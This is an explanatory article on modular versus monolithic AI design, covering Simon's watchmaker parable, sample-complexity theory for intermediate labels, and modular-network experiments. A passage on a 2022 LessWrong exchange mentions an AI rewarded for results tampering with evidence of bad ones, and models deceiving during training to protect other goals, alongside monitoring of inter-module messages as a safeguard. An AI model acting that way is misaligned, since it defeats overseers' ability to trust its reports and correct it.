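# Modular and Monolithic AI Systems: When Splitting a Task into Specialised Components Reduces Search and Improves Safety

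## What modular and monolithic AI systems are

A monolithic artificial intelligence (AI) system uses one model for a whole task, while a modular system divides the task among connected, specialised components. Programmers have long written large programs in parts, because a part is easier to read, test and reuse. By contrast, a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns grammar, arithmetic, law and programming in a single set of adjustable numbers that nobody has divided into separate parts for each subject. Choosing between these designs for future systems involves cost and performance, and also safety, because people may find a narrow component easier to test and monitor than a general one.

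Suppose a self-driving car has three components. Detection takes in camera images and puts out a list of objects, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead moving left at four metres a second, or a parked van on the right. Planning takes in that list and puts out a path, which is a series of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Control turns the path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Each component is a *module*, which does one part of a task and can be built or replaced without rebuilding the rest. Engineers could install a better detector without changing the planner, as long as the new detector puts out the same kind of list. The list is an *interface*, the defined form in which one module passes information to another. A *modular system* consists of specialised modules joined by interfaces that its designers specify.

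The same car could run on a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. This would be a *monolithic system*, meaning a single model that maps the input of the whole task to its output, with no interface fixed by its designers. The network might well form something like a list of nearby objects in its inner layers, but no designer would have chosen where the list is or what it contains, and nobody could replace it with a better one.

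*Interface loss* is the performance that a system loses because an interface discards information that a later module could have used. Suppose the images show a pedestrian looking at her phone as she nears the kerb, but the list includes only positions and speeds. The planner then receives no information about the phone, even though her distraction is a good reason to slow down. A monolithic network can in principle use anything in the images.

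Sources differ on what counts as modular. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* treats modularity as a matter of degree, the extent to which a system breaks down into interacting modules that people can understand separately. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* (2024) borrows the idea from software development and describes monolithic architecture as the usual way of building AI models until recently, powerful but hard to customise. Techdirt, a technology blog, describes current generative AI as not modular at all and quotes a critic, Boiten, who says people can verify such a system only as a whole. Yet a chatbot product is modular, even though the network inside it is not. Ordinary code receives the user's text, converts it into units that the network can process, collects the network's output one unit at a time, and may check it against a list of banned words before displaying any of it.

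### Parts, training and authority

Asking three questions separately clears up much of the confusion: whether the system has parts, whether its builders trained them separately, and whether each part has limited authority to act.

A modular system's parts can be trained separately or together. The makers of the driving system could train the detector alone, on images in which people have marked every cyclist and van. These marks are *interface labels*, training data that give the correct intermediate result at an interface and not only the correct final output. The makers could instead connect all three modules and adjust them together to improve the driving itself. This is *end-to-end training*, which can be used for both modular and monolithic systems. The detector still produces a list of objects after end-to-end training, but the planner may come to depend on the quirks of the detector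 it trained with.

A component's authority is what its output can cause to happen. The detector can only add entries to a list, not turn the wheel. The controller might ignore any command to steer more sharply than a fixed limit. But engineers could put the same limiter behind a monolithic network, so limited authority does not require a modular design. A neural network that can only output chess moves has almost no authority, however well it plays, while a small module with the password to a company's servers has a great deal.

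Four common designs come out differently on these questions.

| Design | Does it have parts? | Do builders train the parts separately? | How much authority does each part have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of separately trained models | Yes, with specified interfaces | Yes | Little, if a model can only pass its output along |
| Mixture-of-experts network | Yes, but designers give the parts no set meaning | No | None of its own |
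| General model that calls tools | Yes | Yes, where the tools need training at all | Little for most tools; for the model, whatever its tools permit |
| Team of copies of one model | Yes, by role | No | Whatever permissions each copy has |

The driving system with a separately trained detector, planner and controller is a pipeline. A *mixture-of-experts network* also has many parts, but it is monolithic under the definitions used here. It contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them to process each piece of input. One training process adjusts the router and the experts together. The division of labour among the experts emerges from training and need not correspond to anything people can name, such as law or physics. Engineers ordinarily cannot replace one expert with a sub-network from elsewhere and expect the rest to work.

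A general model that calls tools is partly modular and partly monolithic. A language model that is unreliable at multiplying large numbers can write a request to a calculator program, and ordinary code then runs the calculator and inserts the answer into the model's text. A chatbot can get chess moves from a chess engine in the same way. The calculator and the chess engine are modules because they are narrow and replaceable. The model that calls them is general-purpose and does all the work that no tool covers, including choosing what to request. The harm that a bad request can do depends on the tool, and is greater if the tool can move money from a bank account than if it only does arithmetic.

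In an *agent team*, several language-model agents (models that take actions in a series of steps) divide a task and exchange messages. The agents may all be copies of one model with different instructions, so that one copy writes a program and another reviews it. Because the copies have the same training, the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. Their messages are usually in ordinary language, a much looser interface than a list of positions and speeds. The designers may let the reviewer read files but not change them, or they may give every copy the same permissions.

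### Near-decomposability and the two watchmakers

To explain which tasks divide well, writers on modularity still use an idea from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon argued that many systems made of nested subsystems, such as cells in tissues in organs or employees in departments in firms, are *nearly decomposable*. This means that interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible, and much weaker than the interactions within each subsystem.

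Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Walls that insulate well, though not perfectly, divide it into rooms, and partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is almost uniform. He represented this as a matrix whose entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

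In a system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the whole building changes. A good interface is a similar short summary that carries nearly everything the other parts need. Engineers who split a driving system between detection and planning assume that the planner can do without the pixels once it has the list of detected objects, which is false in the case of the pedestrian with the phone.

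Simon wrote that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that a stricter choice of ε leaves even fewer. He held that such systems are nevertheless common in nature and society, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rare. In his own example of an economy, industries trade mostly with a few other industries, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so the theory has to treat consumption as a special case.

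Such systems are common, even though few conceivable systems qualify. Simon's explanation was that systems with stable parts take far less time to arise. He illustrated it with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and must put down their work whenever the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger group, then joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current group.

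Suppose the chance p that the telephone rings while a watchmaker is adding any one part is 0.01. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call. The chance of that is (1 − p)^1000, which Simon put at 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten additions, which he finishes without a call about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

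That figure is rough because it compares the work each man loses at an average interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, whereas most of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten additions. The expected number of additions before a watchmaker achieves n in a row is ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p. This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, so the ratio is nearer 2,000. The ratio falls quickly as calls become rarer. With one call per thousand additions, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no calls at all, Hora is slower, because joining the groups brings his total to 1,110 additions, compared with 1,000 for Tempus.

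Unlike the watchmakers, someone solving a problem does not know what the finished product looks like and has to look for it in a *search space*, the set of candidate solutions that a training or design process must choose among. Simon argued that the parable still applies, because a partial result that the solver can recognise as progress takes the place of the stable sub-assembly. Suppose a safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100^10 combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly will on average go through half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is defective and clicks whenever any one dial reaches its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, at about fifty tries each, and open the safe in about five hundred tries.

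Both safes have ten dials, but the search is shorter when a click confirms each correct setting, whatever the other nine dials show. Interface labels can similarly shorten the search for a working driving system, because engineers can use them to check that the detector has found the cyclist before any planner exists. Simon cautioned that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because all arrangements are equally probable in it, while the watch example probably understates the saving, because the parts come together in the right order.

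### The claim of 2022

A 2022 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks, contains a compact version of the case for modular AI. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, prompted the exchange. Barak and Edelman doubted that AI systems with long-term goals would overpower people who have short-term AI systems to help them, partly because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. (According to a note to the forum's readers, the essay's views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.) They also suggested that engineers might extract powerful modules with short-term goals from a system with long-term ones, and mentioned that components of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning, had inspired improvements in the chess engine Stockfish. One commenter was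 unpersuaded by the example and thought it unclear how anyone would extract such modules even in principle.

The same commenter asked readers to imagine an AI system that writes software for a business and understands code, servers and the behaviour of users. The commenter warned that if the system's owners reward it for good results, it may learn to tamper with the evidence of bad ones. Another commenter asked why one monolithic AI should hold all three kinds of knowledge when they are so different. After someone replied that the boundaries between such tasks are fuzzy, the second commenter briefly made the case for modular systems.

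On this view, monolithic AI will be uncompetitive with modular AI in real applications. Data will always be scarce for predicting complex real-world systems over long periods, so modules have a critical advantage because they greatly reduce the search space. This advantage outweighs the drawbacks of imperfect interfaces. The commenter then argued that modularity also helps with safety, because people can train and evaluate the modules independently and monitor what they send to one another. Each module is also much less intelligent than the whole, and so less likely to deceive, which here means behaving well during training or testing in order to protect some other goal. Eric Drexler took a similar position in proposing separate AI services in place of general agents, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) discusses.

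The argument about competition rests on these premises:

1. The tasks in question are nearly decomposable, so that most of the interaction stays inside the modules.
2. Designers can find the right places to cut, and can decide what each interface should carry, before they have a working solution.
3. Each module can learn from a signal of its own, as the thief learns from the clicks.
4. A smaller search space means that training needs fewer examples.
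5. Long-range prediction stays short of data, even for a general model that has learned from a great deal of data about other things.
6. The saving is larger than the interface loss.
7. A monolithic system cannot discover the same structure for itself, during training, at a similar cost.

The argument about safety needs three more:

1. What people learn from testing the modules separately still holds when the modules work together.
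2. A less capable module is less likely to deceive, and connecting the modules does not bring back the capacity for deception that dividing them removed.
3. The messages between modules contain what a monitor would need to see, in a form that the monitor can interpret, and the modules have no other way to influence one another.

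## Learning theory: when a split reduces search and when it reduces data

The LessWrong commenter argued that modules have the advantage when data are scarce, because they greatly reduce the search space. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs, treats data and search as separate quantities. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate with a given confidence. Search is the work of finding a candidate that fits those examples. Splitting a task into modules can cut the search by a factor of several hundred thousand without changing the sample complexity.

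### Counting candidates and counting examples

The simplest case is a learner who chooses from a finite set H of candidates, one of which is perfect, and who accepts any candidate that gets every training example right. The danger is that a bad candidate passes by luck. Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Since there are at most |H| bad candidates, the chance that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the learner will accept, and solving for n gives

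n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A learner that tries candidates one by one may have to try all |H| of them, but the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of |H|. At ε = 0.01, multiplying the number of candidates by 1,000 adds 691 examples, regardless of the starting number of candidates.

For example, engineers might have 1,000 candidates for each of a driving system's three modules (the numbers are invented). If they can check only the final steering commands, they have to search 10⁹ combinations. Interface labels let them check each module separately, as Simon's thief checks each dial of the defective lock, so they have only 3,000 candidates to check.

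Having three teams train the modules separately, each on its own labels, shrinks the search by a factor of 333,000 but increases the data needed. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the 10⁹ combinations is about 2,370 examples. With separate training, the whole system errs only when some module errs, so the engineers can allot each module a third of the permitted error and a third of the permitted risk. Each team then needs (ln 1,000 + ln 60)/(0.01/3), or about 3,300 interface labels, for a total of about 9,900.

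The increase comes from the separate budgets, and the engineers can avoid it by labelling the same images at every interface. Any three modules that reproduce all the labels on 2,370 shared examples also produce the right command on all 2,370, so the joint bound covers them. The engineers still search only 3,000 candidates, but they need no fewer examples than before, and each example now needs three labels instead of one. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for systems that apply one rule repeatedly. For a finite set of candidates, its guarantee is the same whether or not the learner sees the intermediate steps.

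All these figures are upper bounds: they give a number of examples that is enough in the worst case, and a learner may need fewer. They still show that a smaller search space does not always mean that training needs fewer examples. Combining components multiplies the number of candidates to search, but the bound on examples depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows only by addition. Splitting the components up again therefore shrinks the search much more than it lowers the bound on examples.

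### Where knowing the structure saves data

In the driving example, both training methods chose from the same 10⁹ three-part systems. A split saves data when it rules out systems that the learner would otherwise have to consider.

An arbitrary function from 20 yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output is a table with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows, one for each combination of inputs. The output in each row can be chosen independently, so seeing one row gives the learner no information about the others. If all combinations are equally likely, the learner must see about 98 per cent of the rows and guess the rest to get the error down to 1 per cent. This takes about 4.1 million random examples, because many of them repeat.

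Suppose the engineers also know that the inputs fall into five groups of four, that a module turns each group into a single bit, and that a combiner turns the five bits into the output. Each module is a table of 16 rows and the combiner is a table of 32, so the whole function has 5 × 16 + 32 = 112 free bits. There are at most 2¹¹² such functions, and the bound above gives about 8,060 examples for the same error with 95 per cent confidence, roughly a five-hundredth of 4.1 million.

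The 8,060 examples contain only the inputs and the final output, so end-to-end training can in principle achieve the full reduction in data without interface labels, as long as the system has the right wiring. Interface labels reduce the search, because they let the learner fill in each table directly instead of searching through up to 2¹¹² combinations, about 5 × 10³³.

The engineers may not need to know which inputs belong together. There are about 2.5 billion ways to divide 20 inputs into five groups of four. A learner that has to work out the grouping adds the logarithm of that number to the bound, which comes to about 2,170 further examples, or 27 per cent more. But if it tries the groupings one at a time, the search becomes 2.5 billion times larger. This bears on the premise that a monolithic system cannot discover the modular structure for itself with similar resources. The discovery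 can take relatively few extra examples, but the computation may be infeasible unless training has some better method than trial and error. A general network can also represent functions without any such grouping, so it gets the saving in examples only to the extent that its training leads it towards grouped functions.

### Tasks that become learnable with intermediate labels

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved how much splitting a task can reduce search. Their main example is a parity problem. The input is a string of d random bits, and the learner must predict whether a fixed, secret set of d/2 positions contains an odd or even number of ones. A guess that is wrong about even one position predicts the answer no better than a coin flip, so the learner can't tell when it is close to the right set.

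The problem does not require much data. With 32 bits there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 positions, so by the finite bound about 2,320 examples are enough at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Yet when Wies and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the 32-bit problem, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. Their network was the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time.

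They then paired off the secret positions and added intermediate labels giving the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. For 32 bits this makes 15 labels, counting the answer, and each depends on only two earlier values. The network learned to write out the labels one after another. At each step it was given the correct earlier labels in training but had to use its own in testing. With these labels, the same Transformer learned the 32-bit problem easily.

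The theorem concerns a simpler recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. With the labels, the network can reach any error rate above zero in a number of training updates polynomial in d, meaning no more than some fixed power of d. Without them, its error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d. This negative result shows a weakness of one training method, full gradient descent, in which every update uses the exact average over all inputs. Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates on samples, can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights. Parities can also be learned by solving linear equations, since each example gives one equation in d unknowns and slightly more than d examples usually determine the secret positions.

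Wies and colleagues' general theorem applies to any polynomial-time calculation, regardless of the method. A computer can carry out any such calculation with a circuit of polynomially many simple logic gates. If the output of every gate is supplied as a label, the recurrent network can learn the calculation with a polynomial number of examples and updates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can learn some of these calculations from inputs and answers alone. For example, cryptographers have built keyed functions that are quick to compute with the key but whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without it. A learner that is also given every gate's output can still learn such a function.

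The proof also has to account for wrong intermediate results, because at test time they become inputs to later steps and the network was trained only on correct ones. Wies and colleagues show that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates, each measured on correct inputs. The three driving teams used the same bound when they each took a third of the permitted error.

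To apply the theorem, designers of modular systems need labels written by someone who knows the circuit. In the parity problem, this means knowing the secret positions, which are the solution. Designers also need many labels. The parity result uses a number of sub-tasks proportional to d, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number would bring a similar advantage. Labels at the two interfaces of a driving system give far less guidance than a label at every gate, and they leave each module with a large problem to solve.

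The theorem applies to a single network that learns all the steps and writes them out in order, so the gain comes from the labels for the intermediate steps, not from separate modules. A general language model can get the same gain by training on worked solutions. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which a model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent once its training included the intermediate calculations.

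### One rule applied many times

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same network for every token. Joshi and colleagues model this as a rule that reads a string, appends one token, and repeats the process on the longer string. After T steps, the last token is the answer. They compare a learner who sees only questions and answers with one who also sees all the tokens in between. Both are tested only on the answer.

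Many sets of rules are infinite, which makes ln|H| infinite too. Learning theorists then measure a set's size by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. A set with VC dimension d can fit some collection of d examples whatever their labels are, so fitting those examples is no evidence that a rule will predict new ones correctly. The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to d.

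Here the intermediate steps do save data. Joshi and colleagues show that when the learner sees only answers, on the order of Td examples are enough, and some sets of rules require that many. For any learner with fewer than Td/2 examples, these sets contain a rule for which it has at least a 0.8 probability of being wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. When the learner also sees the steps, on the order of d log T examples are enough, because each example shows the same rule applied T times. Ignoring constants, a chain of 1,000 steps takes about 1,000d examples without the steps and perhaps 10d with them.

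Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since removed the log T, showing that with visible steps the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain. They also showed that without visible steps this number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the set of rules, so labelling the steps of a long chain may not save many examples. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best achievable rate with visible steps, but *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes Li's method as far from practical.

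Most modular systems are not guaranteed this saving. A detector, a planner and a controller are different functions, and examples of detection don't help a system learn planning. Joshi and colleagues show that when every step has its own rule, learning from final answers alone takes at most on the order of T × d × log T examples. If the intermediate steps are visible, the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to T, so seeing them can improve this general guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor. Similarly, the driving example had three modules to learn however the engineers labelled them.

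The saving in computation is more robust. Joshi and colleagues study the repeated use of a rule that looks at the last d bits, adds up a weight for each bit that is 1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. If the learner sees the steps, each one gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can quickly find weights that satisfy them all. If the learner sees only answers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the repeated rule, assuming that certain cryptographic problems, such as undoing RSA encryption, are hard. Joshi and colleagues call this gap in computation "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on the steps.

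They could not tell whether these threshold rules also need more data without the steps. *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proved that they do when a rule has d weights and the chain has at least d² steps. Learning from final answers alone then takes on the order of d² examples, while learning from the steps takes on the order of d. The proof stores a square table of arbitrary bits in the weights, encoding each row as one whole number, and uses the long chain to read a number out digit by digit. The weights can therefore hold about d² bits that only the final answers reveal. The result describes how the gap grows and is no guide to practical sizes, because the VC dimension that the proof guarantees is d² divided by 3,024², which exceeds d only when d is above nine million.

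### When intermediate labels save little or nothing

Joshi and colleagues also give a case where training the component is wasted effort. In their Theorem E.4, each string on a list of D strings has a secret bit. The component returns the secret bit for a string on the list and 0 for any other input, so a learner has to memorise the bits. With fewer than D/2 examples, there is some distribution of inputs on which any learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of being wrong at least a quarter of the time.

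The composed task applies the component twice. The first application appends the secret bit to the string, which makes it one character too long to be on the list, so the second application returns 0. The final answer is therefore 0 for every input, and a learner needs no examples to learn it. A team that trained the component separately would be collecting labels for a result that the next step discards. The same would happen if engineers trained a detector to name the make of every parked car for a planner that uses only positions.

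Hanneke and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a set of rules for which the composed task is trivial when the number of steps is even and unlearnable when it is odd, even if every step is visible. Only a set of rules with infinite VC dimension can behave this way, which is one reason theorists usually exclude such sets. Even for well-behaved sets, though, Theorem E.4 means that the difficulty of the parts puts no lower limit on the difficulty of the whole.

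Labels for intermediate steps can also be useless because they repeat what the learner already has. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) constructs a rule that computes the answer in its first step and copies it in every later one, so a learner who sees all the steps gets no more information than one who sees only the final answer.

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) defines a measure of how informative a set of labels is. Each candidate whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has some probability of matching both the steps and the answer of the correct system on a random input. Let q be the highest of these probabilities. The measure is −ln q. Such a candidate matches on all n examples with probability at most q^n, so the earlier derivation holds with −ln q in place of ε, and the number of examples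 becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(−ln q).

Interface labels reduce the number of examples needed to the extent that mistakes show up at the interface more often than in the final output. If some wrong candidate makes a visible mistake only where its final answer is wrong, q can be as high as about 1 − ε and −ln q is about ε, so the labels don't reduce the number at all. If every wrong candidate makes a visible mistake on at least half of all inputs, −ln q is at least 0.69. With 10⁹ candidates, 35 examples are then enough, where the earlier bound required 2,370. For the car, this would mean that any system steering wrongly in more than one case in a hundred also gives some wrong intermediate result in at least half of all images. In simulations with two simple kinds of step-by-step rule, Altabaa and colleagues found that the number of examples learners needed agreed closely with the measure.

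Labels from different sources have to follow one convention. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, consider two sources that always reach the same correct answer by different but equally valid steps, each supplying examples for its own part of the inputs. Learning from either source alone would be easy. Learning from both together can be as intractable as learning without any steps, again on cryptographic assumptions, because the learner may be unable to predict which source's method applies to a new input. This holds even if the learner knows which source wrote each example, but efficient learning is possible if the learner can choose which inputs to send to which source. Designers who fix an interface in advance avoid the problem, provided that labellers follow the specification. Otherwise, one team might mark a cyclist and her bicycle as one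 object while another marks them as two.

Most of these theorems assume steps without randomness, whereas language models usually pick each token at random from a range of likely ones. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to random steps, where a full record shows one outcome at each step but not the probabilities behind it. Error is measured as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If a chain has M steps, learning the single-step rule to within ε/M is enough to predict the final output to within ε. Learning it only to within ε carries no such guarantee, so module builders need to train each part to a higher accuracy than they want from the whole. For some specially constructed sets of rules, learning the whole chain to within ε takes arbitrarily many times more examples than learning the single step to within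 ε, even with full records. For one natural family of random rules, visible steps still reduce the number of examples needed from order d² to order d, up to logarithmic factors, and make an intractable computation tractable.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, provides some contrary evidence. Developers of language models often pay people to grade each step of a solution because they expect a reward for the final result alone to teach too little. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from final results instead of graded steps increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large in practice. The proof also assumes good coverage, which means roughly that the training data already include enough of the situations that a good solution passes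 through. On a hard problem, the main difficulty may be the search for any good solution.

### When interface loss outweighs the saving

The first bound in this section assumed that one of the candidates was perfect. An interface that discards information the task needs removes the perfect candidate. If the list of objects leaves out the pedestrian's phone, no planner can make up for the omission, and more data can only bring the system closer to the best performance its interface allows. The usual worst-case guarantee is also much weaker when no candidate is perfect, because the number of examples it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For 10⁹ candidates, guaranteeing an error rate within 0.01 of the best candidate's takes about 488,000 examples, compared with 2,370 when one candidate is perfect.

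Suppose, as an invented example, that a monolithic system's error after n examples is n^(−0.25) and a modular system's error is n^(−0.5) + 0.05, where 0.05 is the interface loss. The modular system learns faster, but its error never falls below 0.05, while the monolithic system's error keeps falling towards zero.

| Examples | Monolithic error | Modular error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.150 |
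| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 129,000 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.051 |

The modular system does better until about 129,000 examples. By then its learning error is below 0.003, and nearly all of its remaining error is interface loss, which more examples cannot reduce. The monolithic system keeps improving slowly.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the interface loss. If the loss is 0.1, the monolithic system catches up at about 6,200 examples, but if the loss is 0.01, it catches up only at about 96 million. If the loss is above 0.25, the modular system never leads. Passing slightly more of the information the planner needs through the interface can therefore matter more than any plausible increase in data.

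The exponents matter as much as the loss. If both systems learned at the rate n^(−0.5), the modular one would be worse by exactly 0.05 at every n. Its early lead depends on learning faster, which the theorems show is possible in only a few ways. Its designers may know something about the task's structure that the monolithic system would have to discover, or they may have interface labels that reveal mistakes not visible in the final output. Labels can also make a search feasible that would otherwise fail with any number of examples, as in the parity problem. In that case the monolithic error would stay near one half and the two curves would never cross.

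Both curves are drawn as if neither system had learned anything before its first example of the task. A general model that has already trained on a lot of other data starts further along its curve. If that earlier training is equivalent to 75,000 examples of the task, so that the model's error is (n + 75,000)^(−0.25), the modular system in this illustration never has the lower error, whatever the value of n.

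## Laboratory experiments with modular neural networks

Researchers who generate their own training data know which modules a task contains, so they can give one network the matching structure, leave another monolithic, and compare the two. If the modules match, these tasks have no interface loss, because the experimenters built the correct answer from the same quantities that the modules receive. The experiments therefore can't show how often real tasks divide this cleanly, but they can show how much a modular network gains when a task does and whether training finds the right modules. The networks are also very small by current standards. Some have only a few hundred parameters, while large language models have billions.

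### A prediction for tasks with many inputs

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, study tasks with m input numbers whose correct output is a sum of k parts. Each part depends on the input only through b numbers, where b is much smaller than m. In their sine-wave task b is 1, so each part takes one weighted sum of all the inputs (a *projection* of the input) and passes it through a few sine waves. Their modular network has the same form:

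ŷ(x) = (1/√K) × [ŷ₁(U₁ᵀx) + … + ŷ_K(U_Kᵀx)]

Here U_j is the projection that reduces the input x to b numbers for module j, ŷ_j is a neural network of any design, and K is the number of modules. Dividing by √K keeps the output at about the same scale however many modules there are.

A monolithic network has to learn a function over the whole m-dimensional input space, whose volume grows exponentially with m. Boopathy and colleagues model this by giving the function about Ω^(2m) free parameters, for a constant Ω. A value of 1.57 best fitted their sine-wave experiments, so each additional input multiplies the number of free parameters by about 2.5. In the modular network, each module learns a function of only b numbers, so the exponent stays at 2b however large m becomes. They conclude that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with m for monolithic networks but doesn't grow with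 m for matched modular ones.

However, for a task with one output, the test error in their theorem is independent of m only once there are more examples than parameters. The proof also assumes more parameters than mb, the number of entries in one projection. The number of examples needed before m stops affecting the test error therefore rises at least in proportion to m. Linear growth is still much slower than exponential growth.

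The theorem's main assumption is that a network's output is linear in its parameters, which reduces training to linear regression. Theorists often make this assumption, and the resulting formula for monolithic networks reproduced the main trends in the experiments, although real test errors were higher than predicted when there were few examples. For modular networks, the assumption removes much of the difficulty of training. In a real modular network, each projection sits inside a module's nonlinear function, and training has to search for it. The theory treats the output as linear in the projections too, so regression alone can find them.

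### Finding the projections

Boopathy and colleagues expected ordinary training to have trouble with this search, so they devised a rule for choosing the projections before the main training. A wrong projection can make inputs with very different correct outputs almost identical, so a module needs large weights to fit them all. The rule starts with a random projection and adjusts it to minimise the squared size of the smallest weights that fit the data. This quantity is yᵀS⁻¹y, where y lists the correct outputs and S records how similar each pair of inputs is after projection. They repeat this for every module, then train the whole network end to end.

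On the sine-wave task, Boopathy and colleagues varied the number of inputs from two to nine and measured how many examples each network needed to reach a set error. Modular networks that started from the learned projections did best. Those that started from random projections did worse than monolithic networks, even though they had the right form for the task. Even with the learned projections, the number of examples needed still rose with the number of inputs, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks in high dimensions. In a separate test on 10,000 examples with many inputs, modules given the true projections did only slightly better than modules that used the learned ones.

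They also tried a version of the sine-wave task with nonlinear projections, and a task called Compositional CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. In the compositional task, a network receives several photographs joined into one list of pixel values and must classify each one. The results below are for six photographs, in combinations of classes that never occurred in training. Guessing would get 10 per cent right.

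| Network | Test error, nonlinear sine-wave task | Accuracy, six photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 ± 0.223 | 42.6% |
| Modular, random projections at the start | 0.555 ± 0.136 | 45.3% |
| Modular, learned projections at the start | 0.393 ± 0.099 | 49.9% |

The ranges are standard errors over five runs. On the sine-wave task, the two modular networks differ by 0.16, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.17, so these runs don't establish that the rule helped. On the photographs, the standard errors are at most 0.16 percentage points and all the differences are clear. But the rule's advantage over random projections disappeared when the experimenters added heavy noise to the training images.

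The modular networks' gains come from both their modular form and the experimenters' use of some knowledge of the task. In the photograph task, all the modules share one set of weights because the experimenters knew that classifying the first photograph is the same problem as classifying the sixth. A monolithic network has to learn what a cat looks like separately for each position. The experimenters also chose the measure of similarity in S to suit each task.

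### Module collapse and poor specialisation

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small models to find out why modular networks often fail to benefit from their structure. Each task has between 2 and 32 rules, and every example includes a label for the rule that applies. In the simplest tasks, a rule is a pair of numbers α and β, and the correct output is αx₁ + βx₂. The modular networks have one module per rule, and their output is a weighted average of the modules' outputs. Ideally, each module would learn one rule and receive all the weight whenever that rule applies.

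Mittal and colleagues compared four designs: a monolithic network, a standard modular network that set the weights from the whole input, a modular network that set them from the rule label alone, and a modular network in which the experimenters assigned each rule to its own module. The last design performed best most often, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. The standard modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, and the monolithic network was sometimes better when there were few rules.

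One reason for the small margin is *module collapse*, in which a network uses some of its modules little or not at all. A module that does slightly better early in training can receive more weight, and therefore more of the training signal. It then improves further while the others stagnate. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case with the score 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the average share of the weight that goes to the least-used module. If four modules are used equally, p is 0.25 and the score is 0. If one module is never used, the score is 1, and another module has to cover two rules.

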